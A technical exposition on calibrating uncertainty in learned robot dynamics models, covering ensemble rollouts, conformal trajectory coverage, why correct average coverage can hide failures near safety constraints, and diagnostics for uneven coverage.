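A planner's rollout method includes an assumption, deliberate or not, about how the model's errors at different steps are related. In *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) studied Gaussian processes, which give a probability distribution over functions. Established rollout methods often treat the model's errors at successive steps as independent. But if the model is wrong about the function at one state, it is usually wrong in the same direction at nearby states.

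Their simplest example is the system

xₖ₊₁ = 0.95xₖ + θ + wₖ

where wₖ is fresh noise at each step and θ is an unknown constant offset with standard deviation σ. Treating errors as independent amounts to drawing a new θ at each step. In the long run, a constant θ contributes a standard deviation of 20σ to the state, while a redrawn one contributes only 3.2σ. In 20,000 simulated trajectories, the redrawn version had a much smaller spread. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, criticise the same independence assumption and extend the analysis to models in continuous time.

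Chua and colleagues' trajectory sampling offers both options for ensembles. The planner creates 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by sampling from one of the five networks. In TS1, the planner picks a network at random for each particle at every step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout.

TS1 treats the difference between networks as fresh noise at every step. TS∞ treats the true dynamics as one fixed function and each network as a candidate for it, so if a particle's network underestimates braking distance, it does so at every step. Suppose each network misjudges the cost of every step by its own constant amount, with a standard deviation of 0.6 across networks, and the noise in each step's cost has a standard deviation of 0.8. Both variants then give a standard deviation of 1 for the cost of a single step. For the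 total cost of 25 steps, TS1 gives a standard deviation of 5 and TS∞ gives 15.5.

TS∞ seems the better choice for a limit on total cost, because a trained network's mistakes persist. But it accounts only for mistakes on which the networks disagree. If all five were trained only on dry floors, they may all predict the same short braking distance on a wet one, and neither variant would widen the forecast.

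In Chua and colleagues' experiments, the choice of rollout method affected performance only slightly, and much less than the choice of model did. But their planner maximised average predicted reward, and the mean of a sum depends far less on correlation between its terms than an upper quantile does. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the rollout method matters little for safety limits.

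There is also evidence that ensemble rollouts can be too wide. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) compared real trajectories of a simple system with rollouts that redrew the model's parameters at each step. The rollouts spread more than the real trajectories because they added the model's uncertainty to the noise in the world. The paper's method estimates the model's uncertainty and removes it from the rollouts, assuming the model is right on average.

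This does not contradict Hewing and colleagues, who assume that the true function is a random draw from the model's distribution. The width that the networks' disagreement adds to the prediction is needed if their average is far off, but unnecessary if it is nearly correct. The PIT histogram of total cost can help show which is the case.

### Coverage of whole trajectories

For a limit that applies at every step, the relevant measure is trajectory coverage. The model states a set Rₖ for each step k, and a trajectory counts as covered only if its state is inside the set at all N steps:

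trajectory coverage = P(xₖ is in Rₖ for every k from 1 to N)

A trajectory counts as a miss if it leaves the predicted region even once. *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2026) distinguishes coverage of the whole trajectory from coverage at any single time, which is a weaker guarantee.

Recent work builds such sets with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set the margin around a new prediction. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) explains that the guarantee requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Steps within a trajectory generally aren't exchangeable, but separate trajectories can be.

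Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, therefore give each trajectory one score. They simulated a linear system with five state variables over five steps, and used 100 trajectories for training, 100 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a linear model to the training trajectories.
2. Roll the model out along each calibration trajectory from its real starting state, using the real control inputs.
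3. Divide each error by the standard deviation of errors for that variable and step in the training data.
4. Record the largest result over all variables and steps as the trajectory's score.
5. Take the second-largest of the 100 scores as the threshold, and use it to set the margin around every state that the model could reach.

For a coverage target of 95%, the standard conformal rule would use the fifth-largest score as the threshold, which guarantees 95% coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. In 1,000 repetitions, that threshold gave less than 95% coverage 44% of the time, compared with 3.7% of the time for the second-largest score. Using the second-largest score made the final sets 27% larger by volume.

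Huang and colleagues also changed the starting states and the controller after calibration. They compared their method with two that calibrate the states directly. One uses the distance from the set of states the model can reach, and the other uses a box around the average training state.

| Test conditions | Calibrated prediction errors | Distance from reachable set | Box around average state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
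| Same as in calibration | 100.0% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts at corners of the starting region | 100.0% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 100.0% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts and constant extreme inputs | 100.0% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The direct methods failed because few calibration trajectories came near the edges of the region. Prediction errors hardly changed, since the noise was the same and the linear model was accurate everywhere. A robot that skids near a boundary might be harder to model. The robust sets were about six times as large as the others, and their coverage was nearly 100% against a target of 95%, so they were larger than necessary.

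Adding a margin at every step makes the final set even larger. When Huang and colleagues calibrated one-step errors and accumulated the margins, the final set was 11 times larger. The union bound can be used instead, but it requires 99.8% coverage at each step to get 90% trajectory coverage over 50 steps. With 1,000 calibration trajectories, the margin at each step then depends on the second-largest error.

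*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) compared the union bound with a trajectory score on safe reinforcement learning tasks, using 1,000 calibration trajectories and a 90% target. The two gave nearly the same results in most cases. On a cart-pole task, the paper's method verified safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

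To calculate a safety probability, Ma and colleagues check 2,000 new starting states and combine the share that pass with the coverage target. Their formula gives at most 83%, even if every state passes. The theorem also assumes 90% coverage for each fixed starting state, whereas standard conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. Average coverage supports almost the same overall bound when nearly all states pass, but it gives no assurance about a particular state.

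Trajectory coverage also does not control which trajectories are missed. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set can contain a future trajectory with the stated probability and still be far from the full set of reachable states. With 95% coverage, the missing 5% could include every trajectory that crosses the line.

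## Why correct average coverage allows poor coverage in rare states

On the robot's test set, the model's 90% intervals contain the actual overshoot in 8,990 of the 9,900 ordinary transitions (90.8%) but in only 10 of the 100 transitions near the constraint boundary (10%). Overall coverage is still exactly 90% (9,000 of 10,000), and the intervals look slightly too wide in ordinary states.

A simple fault could produce this result. Suppose the model always predicts a standard deviation of 4 cm, but near the boundary the robot on average travels 11.7 cm further than predicted. About 90% of the overshoots there land above the interval, on the dangerous side. When the interval's upper end is at the limit, the constraint-checking rule accepts an action that has a 90% chance of exceeding it.

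Counting the upper misses separately might not reveal the fault either. If 410 of the 910 misses in ordinary states are above the interval, there are 500 upper misses in total, the number expected from a calibrated 95% quantile.

### How low coverage can fall in a small group

Let α be the overall miscoverage, the fraction of all outcomes that fall outside their intervals. Take a group of states that makes up a share δ of the data, and let m be the miscoverage inside that group. The group's misses are a fraction δm of all the data, which cannot be more than α. Therefore

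m ≤ α/δ

coverage in the group ≥ 1 − α/δ

If δ is at most α, the lower limit is zero or negative, so overall coverage guarantees nothing about coverage in the group. For the robot, α/δ is 0.1/0.01 = 10. A 90% interval may miss 1,000 of 10,000 transitions, so it could miss all 100 near the boundary and still have correct average coverage.

The table gives the lowest coverage that a group can have.

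| Overall coverage | Group is 50% of the data | Group is 10% | Group is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Slightly higher coverage in common states can hide a complete failure in rare ones. If near-constraint states made up 1% of the total and the robot's intervals missed every outcome in them, 90.9% coverage in the other states would still bring the average to 90%.

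*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A doctor's predictions about a drug could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage is high enough among older patients.

### From average calibration to calibration at every input

Stronger definitions of calibration rule out some of these failures. The table shows four definitions, using 90% intervals as the example.

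| Calibration holds | Requirement | What it still permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On average | 90% coverage over all cases | Any coverage at all in a group with a share of 10% or less |
| Given the predicted distribution | 90% coverage among cases with the same forecast | Poor coverage in dangerous states that get the same forecast as safe ones |
| Within named groups | 90% coverage in each group that the engineers chose in advance | Errors that cancel inside a group |
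| At every input | 90% coverage for every combination of state and action | Errors that depend on something missing from the input |

Calibration given the predicted distribution (the auto-calibration described earlier) does not imply calibration within groups. Suppose the 100 near-constraint transitions get the same forecast as 900 ordinary ones, and the intervals cover 890 of the ordinary transitions but only 10 of the near-constraint ones. Coverage for that forecast is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, so the model passes.

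A model can also be calibrated within a group but have poor coverage in part of it. Suppose a better model covers 90 of the 100 near-constraint outcomes. If 80 of those outcomes follow slow approaches and the model covers all of them, it covers only 10 of the 20 that follow fast approaches.

The choice of groups depends on who relies on the predictions. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a predictor with a 5% overall error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both groups could be unhappy with calling the error rate 5%.

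*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) defines a stricter form of calibration, adversarial group calibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated in every group above a minimum size. As the minimum size approaches zero, the requirement becomes calibration at every input.

A forecast that is calibrated at every input can still have poor coverage under conditions missing from the input. If the robot has no sensor for a wet floor, the correct forecast for each observed state is a mixture of wet and dry outcomes. That forecast can have 90% coverage overall in that state but much lower coverage when the floor is wet.

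### Why training leaves errors in rare states

Several features of ordinary training make poor coverage in rare states likely. The first is that the loss is an average over the data. In the robot example, predicting a mean that is 11.7 cm too low adds 11.7²/(2 × 4²), or about 4.3, to the negative log-likelihood of each near-constraint transition, but only 0.043 to the average over all transitions. Overstating the standard deviation by 25% in every other state would add the same amount, so fixing either error would reduce the loss equally, even though only the error near the constraint is dangerous.

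Rewarding narrow intervals can make coverage much worse in some states. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2023) gives an example in which the input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is uniform between 0 and x. For a robot, x could be its speed and the outcome the distance it slides after braking.

Suppose inputs x are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and outcomes at each x are uniformly distributed between 0 and x. A developer wants upper limits that contain 90% of outcomes overall and are as low as possible on average. Raising the limit at x by a small amount h covers an extra h/x of the outcomes there, so the same increase adds more coverage where x is small. The best solution sets the limit to x for every x up to 0.9 and to 0 for every x above 0.9. Coverage is then 100% on nine tenths of the inputs and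 0% on the remaining tenth, where outcomes vary most.

The average limit in this solution is 0.405, compared with 0.45 for the correct 90% quantile, 0.9x. The solution therefore looks 10% sharper, even though it leaves the fastest states uncovered. The pinball loss shows that it is worse, averaging 0.063 compared with 0.0225 for the correct quantiles. Minimising width subject only to average coverage causes this problem, and training with a proper score avoids it.

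But a proper score cannot make up for missing data. The robot's model has so few transitions near the boundary that its predictions there depend mostly on data from ordinary states. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem with models that compress their inputs. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose a safe action. If the model discards that variable, it gives the same forecast for both.

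Abrupt changes in the dynamics also cause difficulty, particularly when a robot touches something. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated pusher that moves a T-shaped block across a table. It cites earlier work showing that a pusher touching an object at a single point either sticks to it or slides along it, and that the dynamics are discontinuous where the motion switches between the two. Neural networks tend to fit smooth functions, so a network is likely to blend the two kinds of motion near the switch. If most of its data come from one side, the errors will be mainly on the other.

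The practical importance of contact is less clear. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the controller replanned whenever its model predicted that contact would begin or end. At the settings chosen in advance, this had no clear advantage over replanning equally often at random times. But the test concerned the timing of plans, not the accuracy of predictions, and replanning may not help much if the model is still wrong.

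Recalibration often fails to correct poor coverage in rare states because it applies the same adjustment to all states. In the robot example, outcomes already fall below the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles with the right overall frequencies, so Kuleshov and colleagues' recalibration function would leave the 90% intervals unchanged.

The simplest form of conformal prediction has the same weakness. It sorts the absolute errors on held-out data and uses approximately the 90th percentile as the margin around every new prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that this guarantees overall coverage even if the model fits the data extremely poorly. With 10,000 held-out errors, the margin is the 9,001st smallest. If the 100 largest errors are all from near-constraint states, the margin is the same whether those errors are 20 cm or 2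 metres.

### Coverage on normal and slippery floors

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) measured how coverage varies between regions. The simulated robot moved in a plane by accelerating in two directions, on four maps with both normal and slippery floor. The robot's dynamics model was linear with Gaussian noise and was correct on the normal floor. On the slippery floor, the robot's movement and its response to the controls were 1.3 times what the model assumed.

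The study tested several thousand combinations of state and action on each map. For each one, Marques and Berenson simulated 10,000 outcomes and counted how many fell inside the model's 90% prediction region. They compared the original model with three recalibrated versions:

- One version multiplied every predicted covariance by the same factor, based on data from the map being tested.
- An earlier local method, LUCCa, used separate factors for groups of similar positions, velocities and actions. It also needed data from the map being tested.
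- The paper's own method, OCULAR, replaced position with a compressed image of the floor ahead. It used data only from other maps.

The comparison was repeated on three partly icy roads in Isaac Sim, a robot simulator with more realistic camera images. The table shows the range of coverage across maps.

| Method | Four planar maps: normal | Four planar maps: slippery | Three simulated roads: normal | Three simulated roads: icy |
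| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 89.9–90.0% | 6.4% | 90.0% | 56.7% |
| Single factor | 100.0% | 61.8–71.6% | 99.1–99.8% | 85.9–93.0% |
| LUCCa | 90.6–91.4% | 93.4–93.9% | 90.1–91.1% | 90.9–91.5% |
| OCULAR | 90.5–91.2% | 91.0–93.8% | 90.4–91.5% | 90.1–91.0% |

The original model's coverage was 6.4% because its predicted noise was much smaller than its error. At 1.8 metres per second, the robot moves 2.7 cm further per 0.05-second step on the slippery floor than the model predicts, while the noise in its position has a standard deviation of only about 1 mm. If slippery states made up 1% of a test set, the model's overall coverage would still be 89.2%.

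The single factor made regions too large on the normal floor and too small on the slippery floor. On the planar maps, the typical region on the normal floor was 40 to 53 times as large as necessary. The factor depends on how common each floor is in the data. Coverage of 100% on the normal floor and about 70% on the slippery floor averages 90% only if slippery states make up about a third of the data. If they made up only 1%, the factor would stay close to 1 and coverage on the slippery floor would remain close to 6.4%.

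Local recalibration worked only when the groups separated the two floors. In one test, Marques and Berenson removed the image information from OCULAR, so the groups were based only on velocity and action. Coverage on the slippery floor was 88.9% to 90.7%, close to the target, but regions on the normal floor became about 60 times as large as necessary.

These differences affected planning. With either local method, the robot reached all its goals without a collision in all 30 runs on each of the four planar maps. With the original model, it succeeded in 10 of the 30 runs on one map, 2 on another and none on the other two. With the single factor, it never succeeded, because the prediction regions were so large that every plan appeared to hit an obstacle.

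The study is strong evidence that a dynamics model can be calibrated in one region and badly wrong in another. It does not show how common or severe such failures are in practice, because the researchers chose the mismatch between the floors. They also removed all transitions that ended in a collision from the calibration and test data, so the results do not measure coverage when a constraint fails.

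Zhang and colleagues' pushing experiments suggest that learned models are also sensitive to friction. They trained their model on a table where the block stopped almost as soon as the pusher did. The controller completed an average of 34 of 64 tasks on that table, but only 4 to 23 when the block could slide a little further. A planner that used the simulator still completed 44 to 56, so most of the loss came from the learned model. The experiment measured task success rather than calibration.

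### The impossibility of a guarantee at every input

Vovk proved that when inputs are continuous, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every state and action without assumptions about the true dynamics. At almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, a method with this guarantee must return a prediction set of infinite length with probability at least 90%. His theorem is a version of a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman from *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

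Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof. Applied to the robot, the argument is as follows:

1. Choose an exact state and action, x₀. Because position and speed are continuous, the chance that x₀ appears in the data is zero.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except at x₀, where the overshoot is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length R.
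3. The data are the same in both worlds with probability 1, because none of them come from x₀. The method therefore returns the same prediction set for x₀ in both.
4. The guarantee must hold in the second world too. To contain a uniformly distributed outcome 90% of the time, the set must include at least 90% of the range on average.
5. The average length of the set is therefore at least 0.9R in the real world as well. R can be as large as one likes, so the average length is infinite.

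Some versions of the theorem require the guarantee only at almost every input. Their proofs change the outcomes in a tiny region instead of at a single point.

Physical limits on the outcome shorten the prediction set only slightly. If the overshoot has to be between −50 cm and +50 cm, the set must still have an average length of at least 90 cm. A method that ignores the data could achieve the same average length by returning the whole range 90% of the time and an empty set the rest of the time.

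Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, explain that the difficulty arises because a continuous input almost never repeats, so the recorded outcomes contain no direct information about the spread at a new input. The same problem affects measuring coverage, because the robot's test set contains at most one outcome for each exact state and action. Knowing whether that one outcome fell inside its interval is not enough to estimate a coverage of 90%.

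The theorem shows that no method can guarantee correct coverage at every state for all possible dynamics and still give useful intervals. A particular model could still happen to have correct coverage at every state.

### The cost of covering every group

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the data. The groups can be any sets of states, including sets nobody has identified.

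One way to achieve this is to use the earlier bound in reverse. If the overall miscoverage is at most αδ, the miscoverage in a group of share δ is at most αδ/δ = α. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group with a 1% share, a method therefore needs average coverage of 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 99.9%.

This seems wasteful, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without assumptions about the data. Let L(p) be the smallest average width that intervals with overall coverage p could have if the true distribution were known. For continuous inputs, any method with the group guarantee has an average width of at least the smallest value of

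(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

for c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, this is the width needed for 99.9% average coverage. Values of c below 1 correspond to methods that sometimes return an empty set to save width.

For a Gaussian overshoot with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the 90% interval is 13.2 cm wide and the 99.9% interval is 26.3 cm wide. The lower bound is about 26.2 cm, so the empty sets barely reduce the width. Guaranteeing coverage in every 1% group therefore roughly doubles the width here. The increase would be greater for outcomes with heavier tails, such as when the robot occasionally skids.

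Simple conformal prediction needs at least 999 held-out cases to set a margin for 99.9% coverage. With exactly 999, the margin is the largest error among them.

### Assumptions that avoid the problem

Strong assumptions about the dynamics can make coverage at every input possible. For example, Tibshirani and colleagues note that if the relationship is linear and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, the standard interval has exactly the right coverage at each input. A robot that slides or touches a wall is unlikely to satisfy these assumptions. Vovk's theorem also does not apply to inputs that repeat with positive probability, such as the squares of a small grid, because a method can use past outcomes from the same square.

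A milder assumption is that the outcome's distribution changes smoothly with the input, so that nearby states provide information about each other. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) notes that coverage conditional on the input is achievable in a very strong sense as the amount of data grows without limit. With finite data, progress can be slow. Liu and colleagues assume, among other things, that the quantile of the model's error changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of change in the input. They estimate it from nearby errors, and the mean squared error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to

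n^(−2/(d + 2))

where n is the number of cases and d the number of input variables. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, apart from logarithmic factors. If the robot's state and action consist of six numbers, the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the typical error takes 256 times as much data. Without smoothness, the error can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

This result offers limited reassurance about rare states because the mean squared error is an average over inputs. A value of 1 cm² allows an error of 10 cm in 1% of states. The smoothness assumption is also least plausible where contact or a change of surface makes the dynamics discontinuous.

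Lee and Ren propose a compromise that does not assume smoothness. They treat miscoverage as a function of the input and control its size across inputs, mainly through its root mean square, which gives large local failures more weight than a plain average does. Their guarantee applies to a weighted version of miscoverage, such as an average over nearby inputs. If it applied to miscoverage itself, limiting the root mean square to α would keep miscoverage to at most α/√δ in a group that makes up a fraction δ of inputs, compared with α/δ when only the average is limited to α. For a 1% group and an α of 5%, coverage would be at least 50%, whereas average coverage of 95% guarantees nothing for that group.

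For a safety constraint, the most practical approach is to define the important groups in advance. Vovk showed that conformal prediction guarantees coverage within each group if each group's margin is set using only that group's held-out errors. A 90% guarantee then requires at least nine held-out transitions per group, although the margin would be very unstable with so few. With 100 near-constraint transitions, the margin for that group would be the 91st smallest error.

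The engineers do not have to list every group individually, as long as the collection of possible groups is simple enough. Barber and colleagues measure its complexity with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. Their method gives nearly the narrowest intervals of its kind when the VC dimension is far below δn/(ln n)². For groups that consist of all inputs within some distance of a central point, the VC dimension is d + 1, or 7 with six input variables. With 10,000 transitions and a minimum share of 1%, the threshold is only about 1.2. With a million it is about 52. (The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so these figures indicate only the scale of data required.)

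Naming groups also requires knowing which variables matter. The robot's engineers can easily separate the transitions within braking distance of the boundary, but they cannot separate transitions on wet floors from those on dry floors if nobody recorded whether the floor was wet.

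## How to measure coverage that varies from state to state

Exact states almost never repeat, so engineers have to measure coverage by pooling states into groups or fitting a function across them. This choice determines which failures they can find. The robot's model is a useful test case because its 90% intervals cover 90.8% of outcomes in ordinary states but only 10% near the boundary.

### Coverage in a named group

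The simplest measure is C_g, the empirical coverage within a group g that the engineers choose before they look at the outcomes. C_g is 10% for the boundary group, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, so it is about 27 standard errors below 90%.

The engineers can also detect much milder faults. If they raise an alarm at 16 or more misses out of 100, a model with a true coverage of 90% in the group sets off the alarm 4% of the time, and a model with 80% coverage sets it off 87% of the time. Measuring the coverage precisely takes more data. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of cases per group for percent-level precision, and a standard error of one percentage point at 90% coverage requires 900 cases.

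Checking many groups reduces the power of the test. With 20 separate groups of 100 and the same threshold, a model with 90% coverage everywhere causes at least one false alarm 56% of the time. Bringing this back to 4% requires raising the threshold to 20 misses, which lowers the chance of detecting 80% coverage in a given group from 87% to 54%.

The groups must depend only on what is known before the outcome. Coverage measured only among transitions that ended in a crossing, for example, can be low even when the forecast is perfect. Suppose the true distribution of the overshoot always has a mean of −10 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm, and the model predicts exactly that. The upper end of its 90% interval is −3.4 cm, and a crossing means an overshoot above zero, so every crossing is a miss and coverage among crossings is 0%. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage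 Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, give a similar warning about grouping cases by outcome.

### Coverage gap over clusters

If the engineers do not know which groups matter, they can let a clustering algorithm such as k-means group similar inputs. The coverage gap, or CovGap, is the average distance from the nominal level over K clusters:

CovGap = (1/K) × Σ |C_g − 0.9|

Suppose the algorithm divides the robot's test set into ten clusters of 1,000, and one of them contains all 100 boundary transitions plus 900 ordinary ones. Coverage is about 83% in that cluster and 90.8% in the others, and CovGap is 0.015. A model with 90% coverage everywhere would have a CovGap of about 0.008 from noise alone, just as noise inflates expected calibration error. If the boundary transitions were spread evenly over the clusters, every cluster would have 90% coverage and CovGap would not reveal the fault.

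Reporting the lowest cluster coverage instead of the average makes the fault clearer, since 83% is more than seven standard errors below 90%. But 83% still looks like a modest shortfall instead of a near-total failure. Smaller clusters would dilute the boundary cases less, but each cluster's coverage estimate would be noisier.

### Worst-slab coverage

Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, search for the worst group instead of fixing the groups beforehand. They consider slabs, which are slices of the input space between two parallel planes:

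S = {x : a ≤ v·x ≤ b}

Here v is a direction, and a and b set the slab's position and thickness. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a fraction δ of the test cases. Cauchois and colleagues search along 1,000 random directions in their experiments.

This measure is too pessimistic on small samples, because the search can pick a slab whose observed coverage is low only by chance. Even if true coverage were 90% in each of 100 separate groups of 150 cases, the lowest observed coverage would average about 83%. Braun and colleagues tested intervals with exactly 90% coverage at every input and found a worst-slab coverage of 79%, using 1,500 test cases, eight input variables and a δ of 0.1. The bias grows with the number of input variables, and it was still noticeable with 50,000 cases.

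Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, remove this bias by splitting the test data. They use, for example, 25% of the cases to choose the slab and the other 75% to measure its coverage. If a model has correct coverage at every input, the measured coverage should then be 90% on average. The formula that Braun and colleagues criticise chooses and scores the slab on the same data, so their objection does not apply to the split version. The split version can still miss faults if the search picks the wrong slab. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024), which uses the same split, notes that the result is sensitive to the set of slabs searched.

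With a δ of 0.1, any slab on the robot's test set must contain at least 1,000 transitions. The 100 boundary transitions and their 900 nearest neighbours would again have a coverage of about 83%. A δ of 0.01 would allow a slab with only the boundary transitions, but a random direction is unlikely to line up exactly with distance from the boundary. The engineers could add that direction themselves, but that amounts to naming the group. Slabs also cannot isolate some boundaries. If the limit were a fence around a square field, any slab that contained all four edges would also contain the middle.

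### Correlation between coverage and width

Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, use a property of correct intervals that requires no groups. If an interval has a 90% chance of covering the outcome at every input, then knowing its width says nothing about whether it will succeed. Coverage and width are therefore independent. Let V be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and let L be the interval's width. The measure is

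|Cov(L, V)| / √(Var(L) × Var(V))

which is the absolute value of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Feldman and colleagues also use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect dependence that isn't linear.

In one of their simulations, 80% of cases belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority group with more variable outcomes. A neural network's 90% intervals covered 80% of the majority and 68% of the minority, with average widths of 1.55 and 6.45. If the widths were constant within each group, the correlation would be only about 0.12, so coverage can differ substantially between groups even when the correlation is small.

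The robot's model always predicts a standard deviation of 4 cm, so all its intervals are 13.2 cm wide. Because the width never varies, the correlation can't be computed, and the measure misses the failure completely. If the model's intervals had been twice as wide near the boundary and still covered only 10% of outcomes there, the correlation would be 0.27, which is easy to detect with 10,000 transitions. The measure therefore detects a failure only when the model's predicted uncertainty changes in the states where the model fails.

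### Training a classifier to predict misses

Braun and colleagues treat uneven coverage as a prediction problem. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can predict hits and misses better than a constant forecast of 90%. If a classifier does better on held-out data, coverage must be uneven. They call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT) and compute it as follows:

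1. For each test case, record Z = 1 if the interval contains the outcome and Z = 0 otherwise.
2. Divide the test set into five parts, and train a classifier h on four of them to predict the probability of a hit from the input.
3. For each case in the remaining part, subtract the classifier's loss from the loss of the constant forecast. With squared loss, the difference is (0.9 − Z)² − (h(x) − Z)².
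4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the differences.

A short calculation shows why the result is a lower bound. Let p(x) be the true coverage at input x. The expected squared loss of any forecast c is (c − p(x))² + p(x)(1 − p(x)). The last term is the same for both forecasts, so it cancels and leaves an expected difference of

(0.9 − p(x))² − (h(x) − p(x))²

This can never exceed (0.9 − p(x))², the true squared gap. A poor classifier makes the estimate smaller, or even negative, but cannot make it too high on average. The estimate from a single test set can still be too high by chance.

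Another version estimates the average absolute gap between coverage and 90%. It records Z − 0.9 when the classifier predicts coverage above 90%, and 0.9 − Z when it predicts coverage below 90%. Berta and colleagues use the same technique to estimate calibration error without bins. This version is easier to estimate because the classifier only has to be on the correct side of 90%.

In the experiment with eight input variables, only one variable affected the outcome, by changing its spread. The experiment compared two sets of intervals. One set had constant width and 90% coverage on average, while the other used the true quantiles and so had 90% coverage at every combination of input values. The table gives average results for 1,500 test cases.

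| Measure | Constant-width intervals | True quantiles | Ideal value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERT, absolute gap | 0.091 | −0.005 | 0 |
| ERT, squared gap | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0 |
| CovGap | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Lowest cluster coverage | 86.8% | 88.1% | 90% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% | 90% |
| Correlation with width | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0 |

The true average absolute gap for the constant-width intervals was 0.098, so the classifier recovered most of it. CovGap barely distinguished the two sets of intervals because clustering on eight variables grouped together inputs with very different coverage.

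The estimate depends on the choice of classifier. Braun and colleagues compared seven classifiers on eight real datasets. Each estimate is a lower bound, so a larger one indicates a better classifier. They expressed each estimate as a percentage of the largest that any classifier achieved on that dataset. For the absolute gap, the best classifier averaged 73% and clustering averaged 34%. For the squared gap, the averages were 54% and 11%. They recommend LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, which averaged 69% for the absolute gap and took about 2.4 seconds per 1,000 cases on an ordinary processor.

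In another simulation, coverage dropped sharply in ten narrow strips of the input range. With 3,000 test cases, LightGBM tracked the drops, while clustering missed them. But the strips made up a fifth of all inputs, whereas the robot's near-constraint states make up only a hundredth. Each of the robot's classifiers would have only about 80 boundary transitions to learn from.

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a classifier to estimate coverage, but directly averages the distance between the classifier's predictions and 90%. This average is not a lower bound, because random fluctuations in the predictions increase it even if the true coverage is 90% everywhere. In simulations with 1,000 evaluation cases, ranking nine interval methods by this average gave roughly the right order, with average weighted rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.90 with the true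 ranking.

Their method also reports the share of cases with estimated coverage below the target and the average shortfall among those cases. For the robot, a perfect classifier would give a share of 1% and an average shortfall of 80 percentage points, which describes the fault exactly. Finding the failing states is difficult, however. Zhou and colleagues warn that estimating coverage at each input can be as hard as learning the full distribution of outcomes.

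### Averages over all states dilute rare failures

Even with the true coverage of every state, an average over states can look harmless. The robot's average absolute gap is

0.99 × 0.008 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.016

although coverage near the boundary is only 10%. Half of the total comes from slight overcoverage in ordinary states. The average squared gap is 0.0065, and its square root is 0.080, so squaring gives the rare failure more weight.

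The next table shows how clearly each measure detects the fault, given as its distance in standard errors from the value for even coverage. The last column is for a milder fault, with 80% coverage near the boundary and 90.1% elsewhere. All rows assume independent transitions, and the two ERT rows also assume a classifier that outputs the true coverage at every state.

| Measure | Boundary coverage 10% | Boundary coverage 80% |
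| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of the 100 boundary transitions | 27 | 3.3 |
| Coverage of the cluster of 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| ERT, squared gap | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| ERT, absolute gap | 5.3 | 0.7 |

All four detect the severe fault, but only checking the named group reliably detects the milder one. A perfect classifier does worse than a simple count because its score either includes noise from the 9,900 irrelevant transitions or gives little weight to the 100 that matter. Naming the dangerous group in advance therefore gives the most statistical power, provided the engineers name the right one. A classifier is more useful for finding groups that nobody thought of, which the engineers can then check on fresh data.

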